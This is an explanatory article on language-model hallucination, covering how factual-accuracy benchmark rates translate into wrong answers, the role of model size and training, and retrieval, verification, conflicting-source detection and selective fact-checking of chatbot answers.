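### Converting hallucination rates into wrong answers

The most useful public figures for late 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company revised it in October 2026, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the new version as 3,000 private questions that models answer in their own words and without tools, so search doesn't affect the scores.

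The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. It is therefore the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model answered wrongly. A rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is

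$$\text{wrong per 100}=(100-\text{right per 100})\times\text{hallucination rate}$$

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's model answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Out of every 100 questions, then, the model did not answer 42 correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11 percent of those 42, or about 4.6, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 37 or so.

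The company also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The table's hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 follows from its public accuracy and net score. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its net score and hallucination rate.

| Model and effort setting | Right per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 | Share of right and wrong answers that were right |
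|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | about 57% | 12 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65 | 50% | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 11% | 5 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 4% | 2 | 96% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, and Fable 5.2 has few such questions.

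Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's accuracy was second only to Fable's, so it was between about 65 and 79 percent. Astra therefore gave between 12 and 21 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Which model is most reliable depends on the penalty for an error. The net score uses a penalty of 1, and Fable leads Carbon by 67 to 54. With a penalty of 3, Fable, Carbon and Argon would all score between 42 and 44. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 90 percent, Argon would lead with 29, ahead of Carbon with 16 and Fable with −29. But the models weren't answering under those penalties, and Fable might abstain more if the question included one.

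These measures now affect a prominent scoreboard, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test 10 percent of the weight in its main index, and a low hallucination rate another 5 percent. But under this formula, a model can score slightly lower for answering more questions correctly. If, out of every 100 questions, Fable correctly answered one more that it now leaves blank, its accuracy would rise from 79 to 80 percent, and its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57 percent) to 12/20 (60 percent). Its index score would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination. Penalizing wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this.

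### Whether size explains the differences

Models of similar general ability can differ greatly in how often they guess. In September 2026, on the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared three models that scored 52 or 53 on its overall index at the time:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 50 | 7.5 | 42 |
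| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 63 | 19 | 43 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54% | about 62 | 20 | 42 |

The net scores are almost equal, but someone who relied on Astra would get 13 more right answers per 100 questions than with Argon, and 11 or 12 more wrong ones. Google and OpenAI don't disclose the sizes of these models, so the comparison can't rule out size as a reason for the gap. (Rates from the old and new question sets don't compare well either. Argon's fell from 15 to 4 percent with the revision, while Astra's barely moved.)

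Gemini 4 Carbon is a better test, because the same model appears on the new leaderboard at two effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. Its hallucination rate was 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort. The number of parameters can't explain that difference. Longer reasoning may lead the model to answer when it would otherwise have abstained.

OpenAI's updates suggest that training can change the rate quickly as well. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 8 points between the two versions, while the hallucination rate fell from 60 to 54 percent. Together, these cut wrong answers from about 27 per 100 to about 20. OpenAI charged nearly the same price for both, so a much larger model is unlikely to explain the improvement.

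Among open models, whose sizes are public, the rate doesn't follow size closely. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post on arrowtsx.dev, cites June figures from Artificial Analysis of 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28 percent for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. The post attributes DeepSeek's high rate to training on large volumes of factual text, but gives no evidence. On the new question set, LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent.

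A low rate from a tiny model is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always abstained would score 0. Still, it supports Kalai and colleagues' point that a model doesn't have to be very large to abstain when it should. In their example, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

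Getting more answers right may depend instead on a model's size. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Artificial Analysis suggested that this might be because of the model's size, which Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. That agrees with the evidence from Smith and colleagues and from Li that larger models recall more rare facts.

Size therefore seems to explain much of how many facts a model can recall, while training choices seem to explain most of how it responds when it can't recall the answer. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate in November 2025, Grok 4.20 led a later Artificial Analysis snapshot at 17 percent, and Google's models lead now. Grok's low rate isn't evidence that rewriting its training text worked, because a model can lower its rate by abstaining more often.

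### Two ways to read the scores

Every leading model in these tables went through post-training, which usually includes rewarding answers that match known ones, a form of truth-checking. A critic of scale can therefore object that nobody has tested the strong claim that predicting unchecked text is enough by itself on any of these products. Fable's 79 percent, for example, reflects both prediction and checking. Where researchers have tested base models separately, the results don't favour the strong claim. On TruthfulQA, base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability.

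A supporter of scale can answer that checking supplies very little of the knowledge it helps a model express. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, so a billion marked answers carry at most a billion bits. At even two bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold two trillion bits, more than a thousand times as much. The questions in AA-Omniscience are also private, so developers can't have trained a model on the answer key. The facts must come almost entirely from text, most of which nobody has checked.

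The argument about bits leaves out the written example answers used in post-training, which carry much more information than a mark. Developers may also have added carefully selected text to recent pretraining in larger amounts than they disclose. But neither source seems likely to account for most of what these models recall about law, health and engineering.

The critic explains why models hold back answers and the supporter explains where the answers come from, so both readings can be right. They disagree about whether a model would learn to hold back without anyone checking its answers against the truth. In principle, a developer could teach this without an answer key by training the model to abstain whenever ten attempts at a question produce different answers. This should prevent many invented birthdays, because a model that is guessing tends to give a different date each time. If it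 worked, supporters of scale could claim that prediction supplies both the facts and the means of recognising a guess.

Checking whether a model gives the same answer each time would not catch falsehoods absorbed from its training text, because the model can repeat them identically ten times out of ten. A penalty for errors would help only if the question bank covers the falsehood and the stored answer is right. A model that is 95 percent sure of a myth will state it even when the threshold for answering is 90 percent confidence, and if the answer key contains the same myth, training rewards the model for repeating it.

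Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Those are the falsehoods developers and human raters are most likely to recognise. A false claim that is common on the web but missing from every question bank will usually remain after training, so someone has to catch it in the finished answer.

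## Checking answers against outside sources

A finished answer is much easier to check than a training corpus because it contains perhaps a dozen claims instead of billions. Outside sources can help before the model writes, through retrieval, and afterwards, through verification. In verification, a person or program compares the claims in a draft with evidence and corrects any errors. Many products combine retrieval and verification, but the two methods fail in different ways.

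### One answer, worked through both methods

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a town's bridge opened and who designed it. The model, answering from memory, would write, "The bridge opened in May 1931. Ada Holt designed it and the town's railway station." Holt did design the bridge, but it opened in June 1932, and someone else designed the station. The town archive's web page has the right date and lists Holt as the bridge's designer. Two travel blogs give the date as May 1931, and no page has the name of the station's designer.

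Retrieval takes four steps:

1. The model, or software around it, turns the question into a search query.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the software cuts out the passages that look relevant.
3. The software puts those passages into the prompt with the question.
4. The model writes an answer from them, ideally with a citation for each claim.

The query might match another bridge with the same name. The software might cut off the archive's page just before the date. Even with all three pages in the prompt, the model may answer 1931 because two of them give that year. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested similarly preferred a repeated claim to one from a government source. The model may also add the railway station from memory and attach the archive's link to it.

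Verification starts from the draft. A program splits it into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, judges the claim against that evidence, and then has the model revise:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in May 1931 | Two blogs agree, the archive gives June 1932 | Conflicting | Use the archive's date, or give both |
| Ada Holt designed the bridge | The archive agrees | Supported | Keep |
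| Holt designed the railway station | None | Unknown | Remove, or mark as unconfirmed |

Verification can also fail. If the program copies out "she also designed the town's railway station" without replacing "she" with her name, the search will find nothing useful. A program that accepts any claim with at least one supporting page will pass the wrong date. One that deletes every claim without evidence will remove true facts that few pages mention. Verification also checks only what the draft contains, so it won't detect that the answer left out the bridge's closure last year.

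A checker's accuracy also depends on how much of each page it reads. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that SAFE, a widely used checker, reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one because the extract is ambiguous.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

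Search works very well on short questions with one undisputed answer. Fan and colleagues note that a version of GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1 percent on SimpleQA, which leaves little room to improve because about 3 percent of the test's own answers are probably wrong. They built HalluHard to measure something closer to ordinary use, in which people ask open questions and then follow up.

The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

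For the three subjects other than programming, a judging program extracts individual claims and runs up to five rounds of searching on each. It can open the full text of web pages and PDFs. A claim fails if the cited source doesn't exist, has the wrong details, or doesn't support what the model wrote. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the program fails a whole answer if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

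The paper calls the share of failures a hallucination rate, but it measures how often the cited source doesn't support the claim, not how often the claim is false. A true claim fails if the model cited the wrong source for it, and a false claim can pass if the cited page makes the same mistake.

The table shows failure rates, in percent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search. They judged up to 1,500 claims per model in each of the first three subjects, and 600 programming answers.

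| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by slightly less than a third for GPT-5.2. The rate was slightly higher with search for Opus on programming and GPT-5.2 on law, but both differences are small enough to be chance. The models date from late 2025, and current ones probably do better than the table suggests, because larger and newer models in the same families had lower rates without search (GPT-5 averaged 71.8 percent, and its smallest version 85.1).

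On the research questions, search mostly fixed the problem of bad references. The share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Opus. Search was much less effective at reducing claims that their source didn't support. Their share fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent for GPT-5.2, though it fell further for Opus, from 83.9 to 29.5 percent.

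So a model that no longer invents papers may still misreport their contents. In one example from the paper, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA study but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the study requires answers that don't change over time. Someone who checked only that the study exists would miss the mistake.

Fan and colleagues suspect that this happens because some kinds of facts appear on the web more often than others. A paper's title turns up in many places, while its details may appear only in its full text. If they are right, this is the same pattern seen with rare facts, and search should help as long as the model reads the full text. Often the models couldn't, because they had no way to open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, whereas Claude relied more on encyclopedic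 pages, which may explain part of the gap between them.

The judging program also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates annotated more than 120 claims and agreed on 92.5 percent of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The program matched their joint verdict on 87.9 percent. It is accurate enough for readers to trust the large differences in the table, but not the small ones.

Errors also carried over within a conversation. Depending on the model, 3 to 20 percent of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later ones, and the failure rate rose from turn to turn on the subjects with citations. A model's earlier answers, including their mistakes, become context for its later ones. Checking each answer before the conversation continues, rather than only at the end, would keep some of those mistakes out of later answers.

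### Planted pages

Retrieval makes an answer depend on whatever the search engine finds, including pages that someone published to mislead. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. Of the 450 responses, 33 percent repeated the false claim, and 56 linked to the network's articles. Two-thirds of the prompts pushed towards the false claim, so 33 percent is not the rate an ordinary user would encounter.

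Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues got much lower figures later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 responses. Five percent repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly on subjects that reputable outlets had covered little, so the researchers blamed gaps in coverage more than successful manipulation.

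Both audits tested finished products, so they can't fully separate the effects of search from those of training. A link to a Pravda article is good evidence that search retrieved it, but a false claim without a link could have come from either. Waight and colleagues' work on state media concerns what models learn in training. The remedies also differ, because a search company can drop a site from its results the same day, while a developer can't easily remove the site's claims from a trained model.

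Gaps in coverage make it harder to rely on retrieval for rare facts. A model most needs to search for these facts, but a single planted page about them also has the least competition from other pages.

### Pages that disagree

Where other pages do exist, a checker can look for disagreement. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, cite earlier research in which a quarter of open questions brought up contradictory evidence, even though the questions themselves were unambiguous. Common checking methods pool all the documents and pass a claim if any of them supports it. ConflictScore instead labels each claim against each document as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. For one claim, the degree of conflict is

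$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}$$

where D⁺ is the set of documents that support it and D⁻ the set that contradict it. The wrong opening date has two blogs for it and the archive against it, so it scores 1/3. A pooled check would simply have passed it.

A Google model using this method correctly judged whether the documents conflicted on 93.5 percent of 2,293 test items, and it found 90 percent of the conflicts. More than half of the items came from collections with deliberately altered or false passages, which may be easier to judge than real disputes. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 of the apparent errors and found that 28 came from faulty labels, such as answers that had gone out of date.

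Detecting a conflict is easier than getting a model to acknowledge it. Liu and colleagues gave three models 100 contested questions and pages that disagreed about them. About half of the claims in the answers were supported by some pages and opposed by others. Instructions to give a balanced answer changed that share by less than two percentage points, and for one model a stronger instruction made it worse. Showing a model the detected conflicts and having it revise its answer worked better, at least on TruthfulQA, where it made answers more truthful. The web has plenty of corrections for the myths in TruthfulQA, though, so a search for evidence is likely to find one.

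The formula counts documents regardless of who wrote them. If 150 sites copied one false story and a single archive contradicted it, the false story would score less than 0.01, and a correct statement of the archive's date would score over 0.99. If only the planted page existed, no conflict would appear. A checker therefore needs to recognise copies and weigh sources, which models do badly on their own. In practice, someone has to choose which sites count as evidence, at least for subjects where people have a reason to plant pages.

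### Asking the same question again

A chatbot may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its team then scored the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for accuracy, openness about sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

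The results were mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. This counts in the models' favour, since one would expect them to have absorbed falsehoods on these subjects.

Most of the errors were of other kinds. Some chatbots gave outdated policies or figures as current, and some presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

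Outside checking is useful for rules that change or vary by place, because an official page usually settles what they are. A model may have learned an outdated rule from text that was true when someone wrote it. But access to the right page doesn't guarantee a stable answer. A chatbot's reply can change because the model samples its words at random, the search results have changed, or the company has updated the product. Someone who asks only once won't see this variation, and twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often it happens.

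*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency more systematically, on tasks that most people find easy. Google DeepMind released the test on 24 November. Its 544 prompts come in families of four close variants and include simple sums, formatting instructions, and a picture in which the model has to count the coffee mugs that aren't steaming. A model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently across repeated runs and across the variants.

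Of 18 models, the top five got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right and could solve every family given several tries. But they solved only 80.5 to 92.4 percent of families consistently, and the weakest models fell much further. Even a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time, and sixteen in a row only 61 percent, if its errors are independent.

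Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The article overstates the problem when it concludes that the best model still gets roughly one easy question in thirteen wrong. The figure refers to families of questions, not individual questions. Kelly and colleagues were also looking for weak spots, so they kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Ordinary easy questions should cause fewer failures.

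The exam tests models without search or other tools. Most of their wrong answers have little to do with what the web contains, because 73 percent come from errors in visual perception. Longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model can't look up the number of steaming mugs in a new photograph, for example. Some errors would therefore remain even with cleaner training text and retrieval.

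### Which claims to check

Supporters of scale have an argument against relying on outside checks:

1. To check a claim, a system needs evidence, and most evidence is text that somebody wrote.
2. To judge whether the evidence supports the claim, the system has to understand both, and to decide whether the source deserves trust.
3. It could look for further evidence about the source, but it has to stop somewhere.
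4. So every system relies on some knowledge that it hasn't checked, and a language model gets that knowledge mainly from pretraining.

The argument that some knowledge must go unchecked is sound, but it doesn't follow that the claims in a particular answer should go unchecked. A historian relies on unchecked knowledge to read an archive, but still looks up the date of a bridge instead of trusting memory.

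Cost is a more practical objection. In the HalluHard trial, the searches needed to judge ten answers, which contained about 120 claims, cost around 11 cents. Running the model that judged the evidence cost extra. The expense is trivial for a legal brief, but for a service that produces a billion answers a day, the searches alone would cost about $11 million a day, and users would have to wait for them. Human checking is far slower. The two postgraduates needed around ten hours for a similar number of claims.

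The usual reply is that a system can save its checks for claims that are doubtful or costly to get wrong. Let p be the probability that a claim is right, L the loss if a wrong claim goes unnoticed, r the share of wrong claims that a check catches, and c the cost of the check. Leaving aside true claims that the check wrongly rejects, it is worth making when

$$r(1-p)L > c$$

Suppose a check costs 5 cents and catches 90 percent of errors. If a mistake costs the user $1, the system should check any claim that is less than about 94.4 percent likely to be right. If a mistake costs $1,000, the threshold rises to about 99.994 percent.

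This policy depends on how accurately the model estimates p. A model might give 99 percent confidence to claims that are right only 90 percent of the time. If each mistake costs $1, checking one of those claims would cost 5 cents and save 9 cents on average, but the system would check none of them.

Selective checking needs confidence scores that are calibrated and also tend to be higher for true claims than for false ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are each 99 percent likely to be right and 200 are each 70 percent likely. On average 68 are wrong, and 60 of those are in the less certain group. If the model's scores separate the two groups, a checker can find those 60 errors by checking only 200 claims. A model that gives every claim a confidence of 93.2 percent is also perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which claims to check, and 200 random checks would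 find about 14 errors.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. The models often declined to answer questions about artworks and papers that didn't exist, but tended to guess about real ones that few people had written about. One or two mentions of a subject may be enough to make a model answer, but not enough to make it answer correctly. A system that searched only when the model was inclined to abstain would miss many of these guesses.

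Falsehoods that the model absorbed in training are even harder to catch. Suppose that 20 of the claims in the 99 percent group are myths that the model learned from thousands of pages. Accuracy in that group falls from 99 to 96.5 percent, a drop that might barely show up in a general calibration test. But a system that checks only the doubtful group will miss all 20.

It makes little sense to ask a model how sure it is about claims with serious consequences. Nobody can establish that its confidence is accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point without tens of thousands of verified claims of the same kind. A medical or legal service would do better to check every drug dose and case citation, whatever the model's confidence, and use confidence only to rank the rest. It could also check a random sample of the claims it would otherwise let through. If 3 or 4 percent of the sample were wrong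 where the model had implied 1 percent, the service would have found a problem that the model's confidence alone could not reveal.
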